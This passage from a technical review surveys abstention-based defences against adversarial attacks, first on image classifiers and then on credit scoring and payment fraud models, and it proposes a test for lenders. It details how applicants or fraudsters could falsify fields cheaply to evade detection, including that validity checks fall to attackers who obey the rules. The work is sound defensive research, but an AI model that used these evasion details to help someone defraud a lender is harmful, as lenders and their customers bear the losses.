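If γ equals ε, the rate of accepted mistakes under attack is no higher than the model's ordinary error rate, F(0). But the rule leaves a share F(ε) of clean inputs without a correct decision, the same share that the model would get wrong under attack if it had no rule. For a classifier with ordinary training, that is almost every input. In the CIFAR-10 test by Pang and colleagues described earlier, a rule with γ at the attackers' limit of 8 steps would have left at most 0.2% of the clean photographs with a correct decision. A narrower band would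 leave more clean inputs with a correct decision, but attackers could push many inputs past it.

Adversarial training reduces the share of clean inputs that a model leaves undecided when it abstains near its decision boundary. During training, an attack alters each input as harmfully as it can within its budget, and the model learns from the altered version. This tends to move the boundary farther from the training inputs. With γ set to 8 steps, the adversarially trained classifier that Laidlaw and Feizi tested still decided 49.7% of clean photographs correctly.

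The rule is easy to apply to logistic regression, where the log-odds give the distance from the boundary. With a neural network, the system has to attack every input itself and abstain if a small change flips the prediction.

### An abstain class inside the classifier

Laidlaw and Feizi developed Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which adds "abstain" to the network as an extra class. On a clean input, the training loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the right class. On an attacked input, it is −ln(p_y + p_a), where p_a is the probability of the abstain class. A weight λ sets how much the attacked inputs count toward the total loss.

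Suppose a future defaulter alters an application, and the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to default, 0.1 to repayment and 0.8 to abstaining. Ordinary adversarial training counts only the probability of the correct class, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. CARL also counts the probability of abstaining, so its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The same output on a clean application would still have a loss of 2.3, so training encourages abstention only where attacks are likely to end up.

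Training this way was difficult. The attacks sometimes missed narrow gaps between the correct-class and abstention regions because their large steps jumped over them. A network trained against one attack also tended to be weak against another. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore mixed attacks during training and tested each CARL network against six adaptive ones, counting the attack as successful if any of the six worked. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps.

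| Model | Clean images decided correctly | Clean images withheld | Attacked images decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rule | 77.1% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Boundary rule, 4 steps | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| Boundary rule, 8 steps | 49.7% | 47.7% | 11.7% |
| CARL, few abstentions | 82.1% | 3.7% | 55.2% |
| CARL, more abstentions | 64.4% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, most abstentions | 52.8% | 46.5% | 12.1% |

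Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL beats the boundary rule. On these photographs, the gain is only a point or two, although CARL faced more attacks and needs only one pass through the network per input. The gain was clearer on MNIST digits, where CARL made wrong decisions on 3.8% of inputs under attack, compared with 8.0% for adversarial training alone, at the same clean accuracy of 98.4%.

None of these models would be a good detector of CIFAR-10 attacks. Only one CARL setting kept false alarms below 5%, and the network trained with it made more mistakes under attack than the adversarially trained classifier that never abstained.

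One abstain class may also be too few for a simple model. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) give an example with a single feature. Clean inputs lie in the middle of its range and adversarial inputs on both sides. A linear model with one abstain class has only one cutoff, so it can abstain on only one side, and its error rate is 0.34. A second abstain class adds a cutoff on the other side and brings the error rate below 0.1. Decision trees can split a feature at several points, so they could solve this example with one abstain class.

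### Charging for every abstention

CARL's objective has no penalty for abstaining on an attacked input. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead assigns a loss of 1 when the model makes a wrong prediction and c whenever it abstains, as in Chow's rule, and trains against the alteration that causes the highest loss. Its objective therefore also covers attackers who try to make the model abstain.

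ATRO trains one function to make the decision and another to decide whether to abstain. If both are linear, the worst attack can be calculated directly, so training does not need to search for it. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift a function's value by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, the largest shift is 0.1. A lender could use the same calculation for a logistic scoring model, but only for numerical fields that applicants can alter.

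Kato and colleagues tested ATRO on four non-image data sets. One of them, "australian", is almost certainly the well-known set of Australian credit card applications. The table shows the results with c = 0.2 and an attack ten times as large as the one used in training. The loss appears to count an abstention as a fifth of a mistake.

| Model | Clean inputs withheld | Attacked inputs withheld | Loss on clean inputs | Loss on attacked inputs |
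|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rule | 0% | 0% | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Rule trained without attacks | 19.4% | 0% | 0.142 | 0.492 |
| ATRO | 18.3% | 15.1% | 0.131 | 0.131 |

The rule trained without attacks abstained on a fifth of clean applications but on no attacked ones, and the model got about half of the attacked ones wrong. ATRO kept the loss as low under attack as on clean data. Its abstentions would not have revealed the attack, however, because it abstained slightly less often on attacked applications than on clean ones. With an attack ten times larger still, every model had a loss of 0.553 and neither rule abstained on anything.

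The experiment used only 500 samples per trial, and the attacker could change every feature. It still shows that training can protect a model's decisions without making its abstentions a sign of attack.

### Coupled confidence scores

A simple confidence threshold can beat training a classifier and its abstention rule together. Pang and colleagues adapted two jointly trained methods, CARL and ATRO, to their own CIFAR-10 tests and compared them with an adversarially trained network that abstained when its confidence was low. The attackers were fixed, and each threshold kept at least 95% of correct decisions. Accuracy on the attacked images that the models accepted was 57.3% with the confidence threshold, 51.7% with CARL and 36.0% with ATRO.

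Their own method starts from what they call true confidence, the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Nobody knows this for a new input, so a small extra network estimates it. The network produces a factor between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by the model's ordinary confidence to get a "rectified" confidence.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.7 probability of repaying.

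- If the applicant would repay, true confidence is 0.7 and the ideal factor is 1.
- If the applicant would default, true confidence is 0.3 and the ideal factor is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

If the estimated factor is off by at most 0.1, rectified confidence is at least 0.63 for the applicant who would repay and at most 0.37 for the one who would default, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Pang and colleagues prove that this threshold always works if ordinary confidence is high enough for the size of the error in the factor. For an error of up to 0.1, it has to exceed 0.56.

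The proof requires the extra network to estimate the factor accurately even for attacked inputs, which is the hard part. With only two outcomes, a network that detected that "repays" was wrong would also have predicted that the applicant would default, so it would have solved the original classification problem. This fits Tramèr's result that detection is nearly as hard as classification. In the image tests, only about half of the adversarial inputs met the conditions of the proof.

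Rectified confidence raised accuracy on accepted attacked images only slightly, from 57.3% to 58.2%. Pang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that searched for the smallest change that would both fool the classifier and give the image a higher rectified confidence than the median training image. These changes were about 2.6 times as large as the changes needed only to fool the classifier. This ratio probably overstates the protection, because a rule that keeps 95% of correct decisions would accept images with rectified confidence well below the median.

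### The cost of abstaining after a small change

If a test doesn't penalise abstaining on altered inputs, a model can do well by abstaining after almost any change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) found this behaviour in CCAT, an earlier method that trains a network to be less confident on attacked images. On MNIST, CCAT abstained on 1.8% of clean digits and withstood attacks on 75.5% of digits. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make it abstain.

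A lender with such a model might refer an applicant who rounded an income of 41,800 up to 42,000 to a reviewer, even though the right decision is the same for both figures. The lender would pay as much for this review as for any other and gain nothing from it.

Chen and colleagues penalize the model for abstaining on an altered input, and the penalty never rises as the change gets larger. In one version, abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake for changes up to a chosen fraction of the attacker's budget, which is the largest change allowed, and not at all for larger changes. In another, the penalty falls gradually, for example as (1 − r/ε)², where r is the size of the change and ε is the budget. Abstaining after a change of half the budget is then penalized a quarter as much as a mistake. The attacker chooses the change that causes the largest loss.

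Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) takes an adversarially trained classifier, searches around each input for a point with a different prediction, and abstains if it finds one. This applies the boundary rule to an already trained model, with a small search radius. On CIFAR-10, the radius was about 1.4 steps per pixel, and CPR abstained on about 5% of the clean images that the classifier got right.

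A lending example shows why a narrow abstention band can help. Suppose attackers can shift an applicant's log-odds by up to 2, and every applicant starts at least 1.5 from the boundary, on the correct side. Without abstention, attackers can get a wrong decision for anyone who starts less than 2 from the boundary. If the model abstains within 0.5 of the boundary, they cannot get a wrong decision for anyone, and a shift of less than 1 does not cause an abstention. Real applicants are less well separated, and abstaining cannot prevent every mistake on those who start closer to the boundary.

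The tests used adaptive attacks. Some were designed to find small changes that would make the model abstain. Others were designed to find larger changes that would produce the same wrong prediction at both the altered image and the nearby point that the rule checks. An attack counted as successful if any version of it worked.

With a budget of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total loss by at least 12.8% compared with the best alternative, under every abstention penalty Chen and colleagues used. With 16 steps, twice the budget used in training, the smallest reduction was 7.3%, from 0.849 to 0.787. A loss of 1 would mean that the attacker could do the maximum damage on every image. With 8 steps, CCAT's loss was 0.723 when abstaining on altered images carried no penalty, and 1 when abstaining was penalized for changes of up to 5% of the budget, or 0.4 of a step.

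The best alternative on CIFAR-10 also used a classifier that had already been adversarially trained, with a plain confidence threshold for rejecting inputs. The coupled scores of Pang and colleagues did slightly worse under these attacks. On this evidence, having a robust classifier matters more than training the rejection rule with it.

Penalizing a model for abstaining after small changes to its input makes sense for a lender that mainly wants correct decisions, but not for one that also wants to know about small lies in applications.

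### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) compares six existing forms of adversarial training by how well the resulting image classifiers abstain. It also proposes a seventh, evidential adversarial training.

An evidential network assigns each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. The average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. A larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around the average probabilities. The abstention score is the entropy of these averages. The table applies this to a lender's two classes.

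| Evidence for repayment and default | Dirichlet parameters | Average probability of repayment | Standard deviation | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 bit |
| 8 and 0 | 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 80 and 8 | 81 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.47 bits |

The applicants with average probabilities of 0.9 get the same abstention score, although the network has much more evidence about one of them. The score depends on the total amount of evidence only through the averages, so the rule is a form of ambiguity rejection.

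The training objective has two parts. An evidential loss, computed on clean inputs, rewards evidence for the right class and penalizes evidence for the others. For the alignment loss, an attack searches for the altered input whose Dirichlet parameters differ most from those of the original on a logarithmic scale, and the loss penalizes that difference. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an alteration changes the logarithm of every parameter by at most 0.1, no class probability can change by a factor of more than e^0.2, or about 1.22. A default probability of 0.10 could then rise to at most about 0.122. Training encourages this stability but does not guarantee it for new inputs.

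Alignment makes the abstention score less useful for detecting altered inputs. If alignment were perfect, an altered input would get the same score as its original. The model would usually make the right decision, but nobody could detect the alteration from the score.

The comparison shows that a classifier can become more accurate under attack without getting better at abstaining. The main measure of abstention is the share of all images that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage, so lower is better. The table averages results on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images.

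| Training method | Accuracy without abstention | Accepted mistakes, averaged over coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.1% | 7.85% |
| IKL-AT, which aligns ordinary class scores | 69.9% | 8.00% |
| TRADES-AWP, the best existing trade-off | 70.3% | 7.68% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.52% |

Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of attacked images a model could decide while keeping its risk at 5%. Coverage was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, which also uses evidence. At that risk, a bank using one of these models would have to refer about three quarters or more of attacked cases to reviewers. The evidential method did better, but its coverage was still measured against attackers who ignored the rejection rule.

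The attack used in training targets the evidence, but the researchers evaluated mainly with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to change the predicted label. They describe no attack on the abstention score. Such an attack would be easy to design because, as with other forms of ambiguity rejection, making the network confident in the wrong class both changes the label and lowers the score.

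AutoAttack may also make abstention look better than it is. Pang and colleagues point out that it returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. The test set then consists of altered images that the model gets wrong and untouched images that it mostly gets right, which are easier to tell apart than two groups of altered images. This would explain why, for IKL-AT with one form of data augmentation, the score separated mistakes from correct decisions better under attack (AUROC 0.91) than on clean images (0.78).

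Sournac and colleagues also report results for PGD, a common step-by-step attack. PGD fooled models on fewer images than AutoAttack did, but more of the resulting mistakes were accepted. In one set of tests, the evidential method's average rate of accepted mistakes rose from 10.4% under AutoAttack to 13.1% under PGD. Its lead over TRADES-AWP on attacked images shrank from about 0.8 points to 0.3. An adaptive attack could reduce that lead further.

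### Trees and mixed-type records

Gradient boosting could use some of these objectives with little change. It fits each new tree using the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, which can be computed for both the CARL loss and the evidential loss. Generating attacks during training would be harder. Tree models have no useful gradient with respect to their inputs, so a lender would need a solver or a trial-and-error search to find damaging alterations, and would have to repeat the search as new trees changed the model.

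CPR's rule is easier to transfer, because it only requires searching for a nearby record with a different prediction. Iceman, the network traffic detector described earlier, already does something similar for tree ensembles. But if small changes can flip most of the ensemble's decisions, the rule will refer too many honest applicants. A robust ensemble such as GROOT would help, but it would be somewhat less accurate.

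The training objectives would also need to weight mistakes by their cost. The image methods treat all mistakes alike, but in the earlier payment example a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a blocked customer. Most fraudsters want approval, so the training attacks should mainly disguise fraudulent cases as legitimate ones.

For loan records, the neighbourhood search should change only the fields that an applicant can alter, choose valid categories and recalculate ratios that depend on the changed fields. It also has to reverse the change an attacker is likely to have made. Image budgets are symmetric, so a search of the same size as the attack can get from the altered image back to the original. Loan applicants usually overstate their income, so the system should check whether it would still approve the application at a lower income. Raising the stated income further would usually leave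 the approval unchanged, so it wouldn't help detect the overstatement.

Even if the search goes in the right direction, the model has to abstain on every honest applicant whose approval depends on the stated income. A lender can estimate how many people this would affect by lowering the stated incomes in past applications it has verified and counting how many approvals change.

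## Attack tests on credit and fraud data

Attackers face restrictions when altering a loan file or a card payment that they don't face when altering a photograph. Researchers who attack credit and fraud models now simulate many of these restrictions, but they usually measure how often the model changes its decision and don't give it the option to abstain. Their results still show which altered records a rejection rule would have to catch.

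### What a small change means

With images, a perturbation budget sets the same limit for every pixel. Financial columns have different units, so the meaning of a budget depends on how the researcher rescales them. Three of the studies below use loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports that incomes in its subset average about 74,000, with a standard deviation of about 62,000 and a maximum of 8.7 million. A budget of 0.1 allows income to change by about 6,200 if it means a tenth of a standard deviation, as Zeng and colleagues define it, or by about 870,000 if it means a tenth of the range, as Niewzwaag and colleagues define it. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before rescaling, so their real limit was probably lower, depending on which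 values they removed.

Categories cause a different problem because a data set usually stores them as several columns, with a 1 for the actual category and a 0 for each of the others. An attack with a budget of 0.1 per column can change a Visa card to one that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, which does not exist, but it cannot produce a real Mastercard because that requires a change of 1 in two columns.

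Some fields are out of the borrower's reach, such as the credit bureau's records and the interest rate, and others have to agree with each other. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the other terms:

instalment = A × r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1),

where A is the amount, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of months. For 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1.01)^36 is about 1.431, so the instalment is about 332. A record that gives 300 for this loan is invalid, even though the change is small. To get an instalment of 300 on the same terms, the applicant would have to borrow about 9,030.

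### FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench, released in August 2026, to measure how much these restrictions change the results of an attack test. It uses four public data sets. From each one, they drew a tenth of the records and kept a fifth of those for testing, so each test set contains about 2% of the original records.

| Data set | Subject | Test records | Frauds or defaults among them |
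|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments | 5,700 | 10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 11,800 | 410 |
| Lending Club | Loans | 26,800 | 5,400 |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 25,900 | 160 |

CCFD contains too few fraud cases to support many conclusions about attacks. Its columns are also anonymized combinations of the original fields, so there are no validity rules to apply.

The benchmark covers a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages their predictions with those of a logistic regression. The main attack follows the network's gradients for ten steps and can move each column by up to 0.1. Zeng and colleagues ran several versions of it. The simplest ignores the validity rules, and a filter removes the invalid records afterwards. Another repairs the record after every step. On Lending Club data, it overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula, and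 on the payment data it restores each category to a single valid value. The most realistic version also freezes the fields that an attacker could not change.

The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Invalid records removed afterwards | Repairs during the attack | Repairs, and only the attacker's fields |
|---|---|---|---|
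| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club data, a tester who only filtered the results would count 11 successful attacks in three runs and might conclude that the model was safe. But an attacker who follows the rules from the start succeeds on about a tenth of all test records.

Attackers did better on Lending Club data when they could change fewer fields, although freezing fields barely changed the number of valid successes. Only 73% of the successful changes in the middle column were valid, or about 2,830 in total, almost exactly as many as in the last column. Freezing fields probably stopped attackers from breaking rules that the repair step did not cover, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

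These counts include every changed prediction. Some of the 2,832 may be borrowers who would have repaid but were predicted to default because of the attack, so the figure is not a count of the bad loans a lender would approve.

On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields eliminated almost all successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues say this is because the model relies on columns the attacker cannot control. The budget also contributes, because under a limit of 0.1 the original category keeps the highest value, so the repair step restores it. The simulated thieves could therefore never switch to another type of card or device, as real thieves can.

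Zeng and colleagues did not test the realistic version of the attack on boosted trees, which a lender is more likely to use. That version needs gradients, so they attacked XGBoost with a random search that ignores the rules, then filtered the results. They measured the damage by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a model ranks frauds above honest cases. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data, or 0.035 on IEEE-CIS. XGBoost scored 0.037 before the filter, the worst of the three models, and 0.548 after it, the best, so a bank's choice of model could depend on which score it used.

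### Validity checks as rejection rules

A system that sets invalid records aside is already abstaining on them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes one in which a monitor quarantines any record that breaks a rule before it reaches the classifier. The abstention score is 1 for a record that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The FraudBench results on Lending Club data show how well this score detects attacks on the neural network.

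| Attack | Altered records that the check catches |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack that ignores the rules | 99.9% |
| Random search that ignores the rules | 61% |
| Gradient attack that corrects the instalment | 22% |
| Gradient attack that also changes only the borrower's fields | 0% |

If clean records never break a rule, the AUROC of this score falls from almost 1 against the fixed gradient attacker in the top row to 0.5 against the adaptive one in the bottom row. Many image detectors failed in the same way, but evading this score on loan data took far less ingenuity because the attacker only had to do the arithmetic needed to satisfy the rules.

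The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and stops careless liars, but it will raise some false alarms. Niewzwaag and colleagues' Lending Club subset contains a debt-to-income ratio of 9,999 and a borrower who had apparently used 892% of a credit limit. These are probably recording errors, but a strict check would flag them as attacks.

Zeng and colleagues also tested clipping, a defence that changes suspicious values instead of abstaining. Any number more than three standard deviations from the average is replaced with the value at that limit. With the income figures above, the model would treat a stated income of 400,000 as about 259,000 and then decide as usual. The table compares the neural network's PR-AUC with clipping and with adversarial training under the most realistic attack.

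| Data set | No defence | Clipping | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |

Clipping gave no reliable benefit, but this test was unlikely to show one. Changing a value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely moves it past the clipping limit of three standard deviations, so clipping seldom alters the attacker's changes. It also alters genuine extreme values, which may explain why the network ranked payments less accurately with clipping. A rule that abstained beyond three standard deviations would miss the same attacks, but it would send the extreme cases to a person with their values unchanged.

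### Attacks with a price

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the usual perturbation budget with a monetary one. They argue that the attacker is limited by the cost of making a change relative to the gain from a successful fraud.

The attacker can submit records and see the model's score. At each step, the attack considers every possible change to a single field and makes the one that shifts the score most per dollar. This shortcut is not guaranteed to find the cheapest successful record, but it matched that record's cost in at least half of the cases where it worked.

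For the IEEE-CIS payments, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three fields. They estimate that disguising the device type costs 10 cents, an email address at another provider costs 20 cents, and a different type of stolen card costs about $20 on darknet markets. Attackers with a $10 limit could therefore change only the device type and email address, for 30 cents in total, but they still succeeded in 45% of cases, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet. With a $30 limit, they succeeded in 57%.

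This is very different from the 4.3 successes that Zeng and colleagues counted on the same data. The models, the choice of fields and the permitted changes all differ. Kireev and colleagues allow only a complete switch of category, which the FraudBench budget rules out. Complete switches are the more realistic threat in payment fraud.

They also attacked a model that screens home loan applications from the lender Home Credit, and assumed that applicants could change 28 of 33 fields. They estimated the cost of these changes, including $10 for a new SIM card, $100 to put a car in someone else's name for a while, and $1,000 for a fake diploma. If the whole loan counts as the attacker's gain, as they assume, attacks brought in an average of $400,000 to $600,000, far more than even the most expensive changes cost.

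Prices can also be used to value a rejection rule. In the earlier logistic example, an applicant needed to overstate income by about 35,000 without the rule and about 62,000 with it. Kireev and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of income costs a dollar to fake. At that price, the rule would make the lie unprofitable for loans between 35,000 and 62,000. If nobody checks incomes, the lie costs nothing and the rule does not affect the profit on any loan.

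The simplest defence in the study is to train a model that ignores every field an attacker can change, so none of the study's attacks can fool it. On IEEE-CIS, this reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would get 50%. That was still better than the 66% of a model trained to resist attackers with $30 to spend. On the home loans, it reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, hardly better than guessing, so the lender has to use information that applicants could falsify.

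Adversarial training on the home loans worked better when it accounted for what each loan was worth to the attacker. Training that mainly protected the largest loans cut the attackers' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Training that assumed the same spending limit for every applicant gave little protection, and at one setting it increased the attackers' average profit. A lender with a rejection rule could apply the same idea by referring large applications at a lower abstention score than small ones.

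The defender has to estimate the attackers' costs, and Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on those estimates being roughly accurate. They also treat the changeable fields as independent, so their attacks don't have to satisfy constraints like the instalment formula.

### Columns that depend on other payments

Fraud models for card payments rely heavily on columns that the bank calculates from past activity, such as the number of payments with a card in the last 24 hours. A thief can influence this count only by making payments, waiting or changing cards. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) simulate such attacks on card data at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. They alter the original payment and then recalculate the columns that depend on it.

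Some values can be updated exactly when the thief changes a payment. If a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Moving a payment to another time is harder, because different earlier payments then fall within the preceding 24 hours. Recalculating everything would make training too slow, so Melo and colleagues use approximations. For a busy merchant, one payment hardly affects the values, so they look up the typical value for the new hour. For a single card, they train a regression model to estimate the new values.

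They interviewed fraud experts to set a cost for each kind of change, on a scale where making every change to the fullest extent costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the network address | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Move the payment by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Change the amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| Use another card with similar details | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

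The defence repeatedly attacks a sample of known frauds and continues training a boosted-tree model on the results. Training stops when the model no longer improves on held-out attacked payments. According to Melo and colleagues, moderate attacks reduced the original model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack.

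A test of an abstention score on card data would need the same kind of simulation. Suppose a tester changes the count directly from 5 to 12 and leaves the card's other totals alone. No real sequence of payments produces that combination, so novelty rejection might well flag the record, and the score would look effective against an attack that no thief could carry out. A thief who switches cards resets the count to 1, which is also the count for any honest customer using a card for the first time that day.

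### Adversarial training on loan data

Most studies of attacks on financial models try to keep the model's decisions correct under attack, usually through adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues tested this method on five types of neural network, with Lending Club loans as one of their data sets. Their attack begins with a gradient search that penalizes broken rules. If that fails, an evolutionary search looks for a small change that fools the model and satisfies the rules. The table shows accuracy on the loans.

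| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five networks are almost equally accurate on clean loans, but their accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to 54%. A lender could not have predicted this range from the usual validation tests. Adversarial training made two networks much better and two others much worse. TabNet's 0% accuracy on clean loans after adversarial training probably means that the figures cover only applications the model should refuse, and that TabNet learned to approve everyone.

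Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether training a model against one attack protects it against others. They limited the attacks to fields that a borrower might influence, chiefly income, the debt-to-income ratio and use of existing credit. FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, shifts these fields by a fixed amount. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The noise attack sets some values to their minimum or maximum. The table shows the share of defaulters that one of their models, a transformer, identified.

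| Training data | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loans only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| Some FGSM attacks | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| A mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

After training on FGSM attacks, the model caught more defaulters when their records were falsified than when they were accurate. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack always shifts the fields by the same amount, and the model learns to recognize the shift. Each model's accuracy on good borrowers is identical in the clean, FGSM and DeepFool tests, which implies that the two attacks altered only defaulters' records and that any shifted record therefore belonged to a defaulter.

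The scoring model had in effect learned to detect the attack, which shows that altered loan records can be very easy to spot when the alteration follows a fixed pattern. The advantage mostly disappeared when the attack changed. Against DeepFool, the model trained on FGSM caught 64.6% of defaulters, a smaller share than on clean data. Altered figures would also be a weaker sign of default if good borrowers adjusted theirs too, for instance by paying down a credit card before applying.

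Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results. The mixture included every attack in the test, so these results do not show how the model would perform against an unfamiliar one. The attacks could also change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income.

Another reason for caution about this data set is that one of the fields in the smaller subset may reveal the outcome. The undefended transformer caught three quarters of defaulters on clean data, and more than half of the loans it flagged defaulted. By contrast, the neural network in FraudBench ranked Lending Club loans only modestly better than chance, with a PR-AUC of 0.308 against 0.20 for a random order.

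### A flag for falsified payments

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an abstention score on real fraud. Its system, GAMER, scores each payment with two models, one using all the features and the other using a random selection that favours features that are hard to falsify. If the two fraud probabilities differ by more than a threshold, GAMER treats the payment as falsified.

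A simple game shows why the selection is random. Suppose a successful fraud is worth $50 and falsifying a particular feature costs $4. Tan and colleagues calculate the fraudster's expected profit per attempt from the model's error rates.

| | Fraudster falsifies the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Model uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |

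If the model always uses the feature, the fraudster falsifies it every time and makes $14.80. If the model uses it at random a little under half the time, the fraudster makes about $11 with or without falsifying it, and so has no reason to pay for the falsification. The model can use a feature more often if it costs more to falsify. For the real system, security experts estimated these costs, and the resulting probabilities of using a feature were 0.9 for expensive features, 0.85 for medium ones and 0.65 for cheap ones.

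The test data came from a large online payment company, which handled about 110,000 of these payments a day and received 200 to 300 fraud complaints about them. The researchers trained on payments from October and November 2022 and tested on the following two months. In January 2023, fraudsters who had found weaknesses in the existing detector doubled the company's rate of losses. The test data therefore includes alterations made by real criminals, which is rare in this literature.

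Tan and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With boosted trees, GAMER raised F1 over the whole test period by about 25%, from 0.534 to 0.666. They also report an average improvement of 67.5%, but this is the mean of daily comparisons with the all-features model, so days when that model failed badly have a large effect on it. After deployment, the company saw 10% to 20% fewer attempted attacks a day.

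The gap between the two models could serve as an abstention score, but GAMER never abstains. When the gap is large, it uses the decision of the model with fewer features, unless the other model has already predicted fraud. The F1 scores therefore measure the final decisions, not how well the gap detects falsified payments. The gap grew in January, when the attacks intensified, but other changes in payments over the new year could also have widened it.

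The researchers suggest a threshold that 5% of training payments exceed. If the company sent every payment above it to a reviewer, it could expect about 5,500 referrals a day from ordinary payments alone, compared with at most 300 complaints. GAMER can operate with a false alarm rate that would overwhelm a review team because switching models uses almost no resources per payment.

The January fraudsters were attacking the company's earlier detector, so they did not adapt to the gap. An adaptive attacker would look for a payment that both models score as safe. The random selection makes this harder, because the payment has to score as safe with many different sets of features. Carlini and Wagner overcame similar randomness in an image detector, but they could change every pixel, while a fraudster has to pay to change each feature.

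### The missing test

None of these six studies tests an abstention score on credit or fraud data against an attacker who knows about the score. Kato and colleagues' small experiment with ATRO probably included credit card applications, but its attacker could change every feature. The detectors for tabular records described earlier were tested only against fixed attackers.

One reason for the gap is that researchers have drawn their conclusions from experiments on images. Simonetto and colleagues limit their benchmark to adversarial training, with or without synthetic data, on the grounds that adaptive attacks have defeated all other kinds of defence. That is a fair summary of the image experiments, but it may not hold for loan applications, because they contain fields that applicants cannot change.

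A lender with several years of data could test this as follows.

1. Train a boosted-tree model on older loans. Set the approval cutoff from the lender's costs, and set the abstention threshold so that it flags 1% or 5% of later loans that the lender has verified.
2. Take past defaulters whom the model would not approve on their true details.
3. For each one, list the fields that the applicant could have falsified, the plausible values, and the cost of each change. Recalculate every ratio and instalment that depends on them.
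4. As a fixed attacker, find the cheapest valid record that passes the approval cutoff.
5. As an adaptive attacker, find the cheapest valid record that passes the cutoff and also stays below the abstention threshold.

The rule's detection rate against people who do not know about it is the share of the fixed attacker's records that it flags. The adaptive search measures how much the rule adds to the cost of an attack and how many defaulters cannot get past it at any cost. Those defaulters are the strongest argument for the rule, because it would stop them even if they knew about it.

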